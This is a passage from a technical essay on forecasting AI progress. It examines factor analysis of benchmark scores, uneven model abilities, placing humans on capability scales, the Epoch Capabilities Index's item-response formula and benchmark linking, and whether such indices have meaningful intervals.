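In an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the combined model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, but the results don't quite support this. When Kearns fitted the S-curve without size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, so the drop from 72% came almost entirely from the S-curve. A first factor can therefore look strong or weak depending on how the analyst converts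 scores into abilities.

Kearns then tested the combined model's predictions by hiding one puzzle type at a time and estimating each AI model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the hidden scores on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, then used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the combined model, 1.473 for five principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant, and a single puzzle type accounts for about 70% of it.

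The advantage over size alone is much larger, so scores on other puzzles evidently contain information that a parameter count doesn't. But the top models' scores on the other 18 tests were already available, and nobody has such scores when predicting the models of 2028.

### What a forecaster can conclude

A strong first factor makes it reasonable to estimate a model's missing score on one benchmark from its overall level on ten similar ones. It also justifies ranking two models released years apart, since one scores higher than the other on nearly every benchmark.

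Finding that benchmark scores fall on one dimension doesn't justify extending the capability estimate to tests unlike those in the analysis. Burnell and colleagues warn that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks included, and nobody has a representative sample of everything AI might be asked to do.

A first factor also doesn't measure how fast models are improving. Component analysis begins by removing each benchmark's average and spread, which also removes the pace of progress. In Krakauer's data, MMLU scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year and MATH scores by 34, yet the two benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component. Estimating a rate of progress from an index requires further assumptions about what its units mean.

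Past correlations between benchmark scores may also not last, because they partly reflect what companies have chosen to train their models to do, and companies can change their priorities.

The first factor is least useful for choosing between current models. Most of its apparent strength comes from samples that mix old, small models with new, large ones, whereas a buyer or a government usually wants to compare the best current models. If a Claude model and a rival have the same overall score, Epoch AI's second component suggests that Claude will be better at operating a computer and worse at very hard mathematics, differences that could not be predicted from the overall score alone.

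## Handling models with uneven abilities

A model's abilities are uneven, or jagged, when it is far better at some tasks than at others that people find equally hard. The objection to a general capability number is that models and tasks have no single ranking if models differ in which tasks are hard for them, and not only in how many they can do.

The table below shows two invented models. Each has one ability level for programming and one for understanding video, and it solves every question up to its level for that skill. There is one test for each skill, with the same number of questions at every level from 1 to 8.

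| | Programming level | Video level | Average level | Programming score | Video score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| Model B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 25% | 75% |

On a single scale, a more capable model has a higher expected score on every test. Such a scale therefore can't represent Model A being better at programming while Model B is better at video. The best fit places both models at 4 and predicts a score of 50% for each model on each test, which is off by 25 percentage points in every case.

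When one model beats another on one test but loses to it on a second, by more than chance would explain, a single ability can't account for the results. A reversal in which test is harder is weaker evidence of separate abilities. On Ho and colleagues' scale, some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, so a sharper test can be harder than another test for weak models and easier for strong ones, even if only one ability is involved.

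### Uneven compared with other models, or with people

If every AI model does better at graduate-level chemistry than at predicting where a ball will roll, a scale for comparing AI models can simply rate the ball test as harder. This order is odd by human standards, but it causes no problem for the scale because all the models share it.

Suppose an ordinary adult takes both tests, gets every ball question right and guesses at the chemistry. The scale ranks the ball test as harder, so anyone who does that well on it should do at least as well on the chemistry test. The adult therefore doesn't fit anywhere on the scale. A single dimension can fit AI models well but fail when people are included.

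The second dimension Epoch AI found among AI models was small, so a single scale is a reasonable approximation for predicting how the next model will do on tests like current ones. Forecasts of when AI will match people at something need a scale that also fits people.

### Placing people on the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to build one by adding groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if they were AI models. It took human scores from published studies and sorted people into Average Humans, Skilled Generalists (such as people with PhDs in another field), Domain Experts and Top Performers. It put committees, which pool several people's answers, in separate categories.

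With all 38 benchmarks included, the Average Human came out more capable than the Domain Expert. A test's difficulty on this scale is based on how badly AI models do on it, so some common-sense tests count as hard, and average people do well on those. The lab also had no scores for average people on the hardest science tests, which made the problem worse. When it filled some gaps with its own estimates, most expert groups moved back above the Average Human, but the Average Human still ranked higher than seemed right.

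The lab's main analysis leaves out eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The groups then fall into the expected order: 0.55 for Average Humans, 1.54 for Skilled Generalists, 2.54 for Domain Experts, 2.97 for a committee of experts and 4.53 for Top Performers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, ties with the Domain Experts. The lab extends the trend of the best models to forecast that AI will reach the Top Performer level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

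This forecast is much less reliable than the interval suggests. The lab lists only two scores for Top Performers, both 90%. One belongs to a top player of GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken, and the other to a mathematician with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The forecast also covers only the kinds of test on which roughly the same questions are hard for people and AI models. The lab warns that a model at Domain Expert level on these tests can't necessarily replace an expert at work.

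### Four abilities instead of one

In the summer of 2026 the lab replaced the single capability with four. Its model is Bayesian, which means that it starts from stated assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best estimate. Each person or AI model has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability, a₁ to a₄, and a difficulty b. If g is the score from guessing, the expected score is

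g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b),

where S is an S-curve running from 0 to 1. A benchmark that puts all its weight on one ability can now rank an ordinary adult above an AI model, while another ranks them the other way round.

Estimating several abilities instead of one requires more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each person or model, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The lab therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a family of models usually improve on the last. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, which the lab named after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

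| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Above Average Humans, below Domain Experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with Skilled Generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Unknown, since nobody ran these tests on them |

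The date when AI matches experts depends on the ability. AI has already matched experts on science tests, although the lab thinks these tests mostly reward knowing a little about everything in a field. On abstract puzzles, AI is forecast to match Domain Experts in spring 2027 and Top Performers in mid-2028. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the Average Human at puzzles.

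The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the calculation far better than a single scale did. But those scores came from existing models and people, and a single scale was bound to do badly because the benchmarks included the ones people find easy. The lab hasn't yet checked the forecasts against later models.

Another problem with adding the abilities together is that a strong one can make up for a weak one. On a benchmark that weights two abilities equally, a model with levels of 6 and 2 scores the same as one with levels of 4 and 4. That may be fair for a collection of separate questions, but not for a task that needs both abilities at once. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability, but the calculation did not converge.

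### Rating the tasks themselves

Another way to find the abilities is to read the questions. ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, does this with written scales for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe three steps:

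1. A language model rates each question on each demand, from 0 for none to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was out might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.
2. For each demand, analysts take the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating, and fit an S-curve to an AI model's success at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the ability for natural sciences was 4.3.
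3. A separate program learns, from one AI model's past results, to predict its success on a new question from that question's ratings. It also uses a nineteenth rating, for how hard the answer is to guess.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. They then tested 15 models. The largest did best on knowledge, while models that reason at length before answering did better on logic and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds.

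Because the ratings come from the questions, adding a new model doesn't change the old models' scores, whereas on the ECI it can. A profile can also explain why a model fails. In an example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the model has only 2. Comparing averages would predict success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

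Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions with a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that the predictor rated success as more likely on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ADeLe predictor scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The best alternative, a language model trained to predict success from the text of each question, also scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further on new benchmarks.

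These results are good for a forecaster who has to predict how today's models will do on future tests, but they are less useful as evidence for 18 dimensions. The two rival methods used the text of the questions, and neither used a single rating of overall difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much a profile adds to one number. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predicted nearly as well as all 18. Predictive accuracy on new benchmarks also fell most for the reasoning models, which most resemble the models of 2026.

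An uneven profile can also distort the ability estimates. Suppose a question demands level 5 in natural sciences and level 3 in arithmetic, and a model has level 6 in natural sciences but only level 1 in arithmetic. The model will probably fail because of the arithmetic, but ADeLe counts the failure against its natural sciences ability.

ADeLe's predictions, like Kearns's, depend on results that a future model doesn't have yet, but a forecaster could extend the trend in each ability. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab plotted ADeLe abilities for 21 models by release date, nearly all the trends were close to straight lines. But the best models had passed level 5, the highest level the questions cover, and the data included no Claude models.

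### Equal on the index, unequal at work

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had nearly equal ECI scores in autumn 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives Astra 166 and Fable 164. Fable scored higher on the software engineering version of the index, with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version, which was a record.

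Epoch AI also tried the two models on its own staff's work, in a test of six models on 11 tasks that included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the share of the requirements for a human employee that its work meets, so 100% means that Epoch AI could hand over the task. Astra and Fable both averaged 65%, so the index gave the right impression here despite their different strengths.

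A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two companies' newer models, which again roughly tied at the top of the ECI. But this time GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Someone choosing a research assistant by the index would have expected little difference between them.

The gap is too large to ignore, though it comes from a small number of hand-graded tasks at one organization. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 other tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Which of the two models is better therefore depends on the mix of tasks, as the objection predicts. The index did correctly place both among the best models available, but it couldn't show how far they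 were from replacing anyone. None of the six models in Hong's test met the employee standard on any task.

### Which forecasts an average can support

A defender of the index can accept all this, because an average can be useful even if nothing matches it exactly. Epoch AI calls general capability plus noise "a pretty good approximation" of benchmark scores. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on what is being forecast.

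Suppose Models A and B, from the first table, both gain one level a year in each ability. A forecaster who knows only that their average is 4 would make some good predictions and some bad ones.

| Question | Answer from the average | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will each model score next year on both tests combined? | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| When does some model reach level 5 at programming? | Next year | Last year |
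| When does one model reach level 5 at both? | Next year | In three years |

The forecast of typical scores is still accurate because the errors on the two tests cancel out, as they would on any broad test with a similar mix of tasks. A particular ability appears earlier than forecast, in whichever model is best at it, and models can do a job that needs both abilities only later than forecast, because they are held back by the weaker one.

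Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The model averaged 65% on the remaining tasks, and that average alone would not have shown that chart-making could already be partly automated.

Whole jobs are harder, because good work on one part doesn't compensate for bad work on another. If a project has ten parts and a model does each one acceptably 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 35% of projects. A model that always succeeds at nine parts and never at the tenth has the same average but completes no projects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on a whole freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a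 best result of 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, which is low but up from 2.5% when the test came out.

However, employers who can split the job don't have to rely on one model. They can give the programming to Model A and the video to Model B, and have level 6 at both today. Even the average of 4 then understates the ability available to them.

A forecaster could still use an index to predict when a whole job could be automated if the gaps between a model's abilities stayed constant. Model A's weaker ability is always two levels below its average, so the job that needs level 5 at both abilities becomes possible when the average reaches 7. The forecaster would only have to learn the size of the gap. But companies can change these gaps. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic has deliberately made its models good at agentic work, such as operating a computer. Across two pairs of models that were close on the index,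 the difference on Epoch AI's work went from zero to 17 points in a month, though the choice of tasks may explain some of that.

To predict when full automation will arrive, a forecaster therefore has to track the weakest ability directly, and the index may not include it. Hong and colleagues found that models did worst on open-ended work, such as picking up a house style from examples or deciding what an experiment had shown. Benchmarks often leave out such work because it is hard to grade.

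## Putting successive benchmarks on one scale

Today's tests will saturate and harder ones will replace them, whether a forecaster tracks an overall index or only a model's weakest ability. To continue the trend, someone has to link the old test to the new one. Linking, also called stitching, puts two benchmarks on a common scale using the scores of models tested on both. Ho and colleagues developed a way to do this for dozens of benchmarks at once, which Epoch AI uses to compute the ECI.

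### The formula

In chess, puzzles can have Elo ratings just as players do, and a player has an even chance of solving a puzzle with the same rating. Ho and colleagues treat AI models as the players and benchmarks as the puzzles. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. It serves as the link function, the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. With a slope of 1, it gives these scores:

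| Capability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. A benchmark with both very easy and very hard tasks tends to have a low slope, because models pass its tasks a few at a time as they improve.

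The formula comes from item response theory, a family of models used in educational testing. These models predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, based on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Testers can then compare pupils who answered different questions. Ho and colleagues apply the formula to average scores on whole benchmarks because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. As a result, splitting MMLU into two similar halves and entering them as separate benchmarks would make MMLU count about twice as much, without adding any data.

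### Linking two tests through one model

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0, a new test has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. Three models have each taken one or both tests.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | | 73% |

The forecaster can link the tests in four steps:

1. Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 0.
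2. Model B scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2.
3. Model B scores 27% on the new test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty. The new test's difficulty is therefore 3.
4. Model C scores 73% on the new test, which puts it one unit above 3. Its capability is 4.

Model C is therefore four units above Model A, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that Model C would get 98% on the old test and Model A would get 5% on the new one.

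If Model B had scored 18% on the new test instead of 27%, it would be 1.5 units below the test's difficulty, so the difficulty would be 3.5 and Model C's capability would be 4.5. Model C would gain half a unit without answering any more questions correctly. On a test with 11 questions, the difference between 27% and 18% is a single answer. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models took about eleven months to gain half a unit.

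Bad luck of this kind matters less on a longer test, but a longer test doesn't help if the bridging model is unusual. Suppose the company behind Model B had trained it on questions much like those in the old test, and it scored 95% there. We would then estimate its capability as 3, the new test's difficulty as 4, and Model C's capability as 5. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks that leading AI companies report with benchmarks that they don't. Models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that chance could explain. This is mildly reassuring, though a company can train for a test without reporting the score.

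A good bridging model scores near the middle on both tests, because a one-point change in score shifts its estimated capability least there. If the slope is 1, going from 50% to 51% raises the estimate by 0.04 units, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.7. But people usually design a new test to be hard for models that have nearly mastered the old one, so many bridging models score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one.

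The scores Epoch AI published for an earlier version of the ECI include results from three mathematics tests: GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for a high school competition) and FrontierMath. Only five models have scores on both GSM8K and the AIME papers. They scored 82% to 92% on GSM8K and 1% to 7% on the AIME papers. If both tests had a slope of 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores would put the tests 4.7 units apart in difficulty, and the original GPT-4's would put them 7.0 units apart. GPT-4's 1% is rounded, which alone could move its estimate by about one unit. No model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so those two can only be linked through other tests.

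### Fitting all the scores together

Ho and colleagues estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes together from the 1,324 scores, rather than linking tests one pair at a time. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the total squared difference between the actual and predicted scores. This takes a few seconds. Every model in the data has scores on several tests, so every model helps link the tests, and one unlucky result usually has little effect.

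In Epoch AI's description of the fit, models count as capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them. These definitions are circular in the same sense as simultaneous equations, which can still have a definite solution.

The best-fitting capability for a model that scored 100% on every benchmark would be infinite. Ho and colleagues therefore use regularization, which adds a penalty for large values to the quantity the computer minimizes. The penalty keeps the estimates finite, but when a model's scores contain little information, its estimated capability depends partly on the penalty.

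The scores also don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 therefore corresponds to a predicted score of 83% on WinoGrande. Using other benchmarks instead changed the estimates very little.

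The overall trend also holds when some benchmarks are removed. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated how fast the best models were improving each time. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

The method is weakest on the newest benchmarks, which forecasters need most. Few models do well on them at first, so nearly all the scores come from the flat bottom of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how difficult these tests are. If so, it also overestimates the capabilities of the first models to do well on them, and those estimates should fall as more results arrive.

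### The index today

The ECI uses the same formula but fits it to more data by a different method. By autumn 2026 it covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It leaves out models released before 2023 because they have too few scores, so it can't extend a trend back to GPT-3.

Epoch AI adjusts some scores before the fit. It rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as 0%, and if a test has a known share of faulty questions, it rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The second correction can be large. The first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had an error rate of 40%, so a score of 38% on it becomes 63%, which raises a model's estimated capability by about one unit if the slope is 1. If a model has several results on the same test, for instance with more or less time to think, Epoch AI keeps the best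 one.

In November, Álvarez and Barry replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's model with four abilities is also Bayesian. Epoch AI publishes each capability as an average with a 90% interval. The new model estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives erratic ones less influence. It fixes the zero and the unit by making the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes multiply to 1, and then converts the results to the ECI scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because their values of 130 and 150 define that scale.

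A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models known only from tests that were far too easy or far too hard for them. The new calculation can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI treats them as 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of cutoff could matter a lot. With a slope of 1, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a gap of 6.9 units between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 4.6. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticized the new version on this point within two weeks of its release.

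The best models now score well above both reference models. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart give Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174, the record in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which is more than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 24-point gap depends mostly on recent tests that few models have done well on.

Anthropic computes its own version of the index, which METR used to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect those benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so the two indices aren't directly comparable, even though they have the same formula and name.

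### An audit of the links

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data couldn't support the forecast. The paper became an audit of the records up to August 12, 2026, for 62 models that Costa selected.

Costa wanted to relate the computation used to train a model to its METR time horizon, but only 7 of the 62 models had both figures. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an estimate of training computation, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a time horizon, but only 8 had an estimate of training computation, and none of those 8 came out in 2026. Companies have stopped disclosing training computation for the models that forecasters care about most, so it would be a mistake to treat the missing figures as random in a statistical analysis.

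The audit also tested a link between two versions of the same measure. METR revised its time horizon method from version 1.0 to version 1.1, and seven models had results on both. (These are not the seven with both computation and time horizon figures.) Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons:

log(new horizon) = a + b × log(old horizon).

If b were 1, the new version would multiply every time horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Costa estimated b at 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If time horizons had been doubling every 6 months on version 1.0, they would double about every 5 months on version 1.1 (4.3 to 5.9 months across the confidence interval). Someone who joined the old results to the new ones without checking for this difference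 could mistake the revision for faster progress.

Seven models are too few to measure the slope well. Costa calculates that seven models give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a difference of 10% would take about 31 models. The calculation also treats the old time horizons as exact, though METR's ranges for them are wide. Errors in those horizons usually make a slope look too small, so they probably don't explain a slope above 1.

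A comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer options, used six models. On the S-curve scale the slope was 0.976, close to the value of 1 that would support linking the two benchmarks, with a confidence interval from 0.793 to 1.159. But the statistical test had only a 6% chance of detecting a departure from 1 as small as the one found, barely above its 5% chance of a false alarm when the slope is exactly 1. The result is therefore almost no evidence for or against small departures.

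Costa's last concern is that the evidence comes from too few sources. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's version 1.1. By a standard measure of concentration, the audit has the equivalent of 1.85 equally large sources. Results from one group share tasks and methods, so they can share errors and aren't independent confirmations.

This figure probably exaggerates the problem for forecasting in general. METR publishes two time horizons for each model, at 50% and 80% reliability, so 26 models would account for all 52. Costa had also chosen models for a study of time horizons and computation, so METR was bound to be prominent. The ECI uses many more tests from many more groups. The dependence on METR is still a serious problem for the many forecasts built mainly on time horizons.

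Costa recommends that whoever revises a benchmark should test both versions on a set of models chosen in advance to cover the whole range of old scores and several model families. Open-weight models are especially useful because anyone can run them again years later. This testing would cost much less than building the benchmark, and it would have settled whether METR's revision changed the growth rate.

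### What school tests show about growth

Schools had this problem long before AI researchers did. To follow children's reading from third grade to eighth grade, testers need harder questions each year, so they give each grade its own test and repeat some questions in the tests for neighboring grades. They call the resulting common scale a vertical scale. The shared questions connect the tests as bridging models connect benchmarks.

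The method used to build a vertical scale can change how children appear to develop. An older method, devised by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, assumes that ability in each grade follows a bell curve. On some American achievement tests of the 1970s and 1980s, this method showed the gap between strong and weak pupils widening with age. When the publishers switched to item response theory, the gap appeared to narrow with age instead. Testers argued for years about which method was right. They couldn't settle it from the scores, because each method used its own assumptions to convert scores into abilities.

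The same thing can happen with the three invented AI models. On the S-curve, Model B is two units above Model A, and Model C is two units above Model B. If they came out a year apart, progress was steady. Suppose the S-curve is replaced with a straight line on which each unit is worth 25 percentage points, roughly the steepness of the S-curve at its middle. The step from 50% to 88% is then 1.5 units, and the step from 27% to 73% is 1.8. A forecaster would conclude from the same scores that progress had sped up by about a fifth.

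Real scores don't clearly favor either curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit about as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores while the S-curve explained 86.4%. Costa's comparison of MMLU and MMLU-Pro was much more sensitive to this choice. The slope was 0.976 on the S-curve scale, 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a related objection to the ECI, that modeling assumptions determine the size of its intervals.

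School testers have a large advantage over AI researchers in linking tests. They choose the shared questions for that purpose, and thousands of children answer them. AI researchers mostly have to use whichever models somebody happened to run on both tests.

### General capability or a shared dimension

The example with Models A, B and C did not require general capability. A narrower ability is enough if it determines the scores on both tests, as in forecasting the score on a new mathematics test.

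Epoch AI's narrower indices show in practice that benchmarks from a single domain can be put on one scale. Its cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general ECI leaves out, and some models with too few results for a general score still get a cybersecurity score. Epoch AI puts these scores on the general ECI's scale so that people can compare them, but a forecaster interested only in cybersecurity could use any unit.

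Linking goes wrong when the two tests measure different abilities. Suppose the old test covers mathematics and the new one covers understanding video. Model B has a mathematics level of 2 and a video level of 0.5, and it scores 27% on the video test. The link gives the video test a difficulty of 3. Another model with the same mathematics level but a video level of 1.5 would score 50%, and the link would give a difficulty of 2. Adding more models like Model B would make the estimate of 3 look more precise without making it more correct.

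Forecasters can check whether a single ability connects an old test to a new one by linking the tests separately through different companies' models. If Claude and Gemini results give very different difficulties for the new test, no single ability connects the two. School testers do something similar when they check that boys' and girls' results produce the same link. Ho and colleagues' data show some differences of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, the test of locating photographs, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Linking a new programming test through Claude models alone would make it look too easy.

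Putting a series of benchmarks on one scale requires a stronger assumption than linking any two neighboring ones. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, GPQA tests knowledge and reasoning, and Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer. Each neighboring pair may share an ability even if MMLU and Terminal-Bench have little in common. A Terminal-Bench score therefore continues the MMLU trend only if a single ability accounts for performance on all three, or if the different abilities keep improving together. Linking GSM8K, the AIME exams and FrontierMath requires a much weaker assumption because they all test mathematics.

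But narrow scales have fewer bridging models. Within mathematics, only five models connected GSM8K to the AIME papers, and all five were in awkward parts of the range. A general scale can also use models tested on MMLU and GPQA, and it includes many more scores. Linking mathematics tests doesn't require general capability in principle, but a forecaster with only five poor bridging models may still get a better estimate from the general scale. The general scale will do better if mixing different abilities causes less error than having so few models. A forecaster can test this by hiding some known scores on the new benchmark and predicting them with each scale.

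## Judging how large a step in capability is

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have ECI scores of 130, 150 and 174. Each new model came out a little over a year after the previous one, so progress seems to have sped up slightly. Even if every link between the benchmarks is sound, this conclusion assumes that the later gain of 24 points is a larger increase in capability than the earlier gain of 20. Whether that is true depends on what kind of scale the ECI is.

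### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives the order of things but not the size of the gaps between them. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10°C to 15°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 15°C to 20°C. But zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one thing can weigh twice as much as another.

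Saying that Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-5 requires only a ranking. Saying that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale, which the ECI doesn't provide because its zero is arbitrary.

Suppose the best models in three successive years score 10, 20 and 30 on some index. The table shows what happens if the people who publish the index square every score, or take its square root.

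| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Progress seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 30 | Steady |
| Squared | 100 | 400 | 900 | Speeding up |
| Square root | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Slowing down |

All three rows rank the models identically, so anyone who trusts only the ranking can't say whether progress is speeding up.

Plain benchmark scores have the same problem. A model that gets 40% on a set of 300 mathematics problems has solved twice as many as a model that gets 20%, but that doesn't make it twice as good at mathematics. Solving the extra 60 problems may reflect a broad improvement, or those problems may all be solvable with one technique that the weaker model lacked.

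According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, which would make the ECI an interval scale. Epoch AI also warns there that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI points.

### Where the intervals come from

Critics call this a y-axis problem, after the vertical axis on charts of AI progress. They accept that a higher ECI usually means a better model but deny that the distances between scores mean much.

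Part of their case concerns the link function. Ho and colleagues use an S-curve on which a rise from 50% to 73% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95% on the same benchmark. Benchmarks can differ in difficulty and slope, but their curves all have the same basic shape. Without that assumption, each benchmark could have any curve on which better models score higher. Someone could then stretch one part of the capability scale and compress another, redraw the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores, so the data would determine only the order of the models.

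One version of item response theory does produce meaningful intervals. It gives every benchmark the same slope, so one unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on all of them. The ECI's benchmarks have different slopes. With the slopes Epoch AI reports, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Even with equal slopes, the scale would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may not rise at the same rate as the ability to do mathematics or write software.

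The critics also argue that the way people choose tests distorts the scale. A new benchmark is useful only if it separates the models of its time, so designers aim for questions that the best models get right only some of the time. The apparent gaps between models on the scale therefore depend partly on which questions designers write. Adding more benchmarks removes this distortion only if each one is distorted in its own way. If the same pressures shape all of them, twenty benchmarks showing the same trend may provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

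The critics also replaced each model's ECI with its rank among all models, and the two correlated at about 0.97. A chart of ranks looks much like the chart of scores, even though ranks don't show how far apart models are. The ECI's smooth upward trend is therefore weak evidence that each point represents an equal step in capability. Unlike the ECI, ranks also depend on how often companies release models, so a company that split one large upgrade into ten small releases would seem to make progress ten times as fast.

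### Why time horizons rise exponentially

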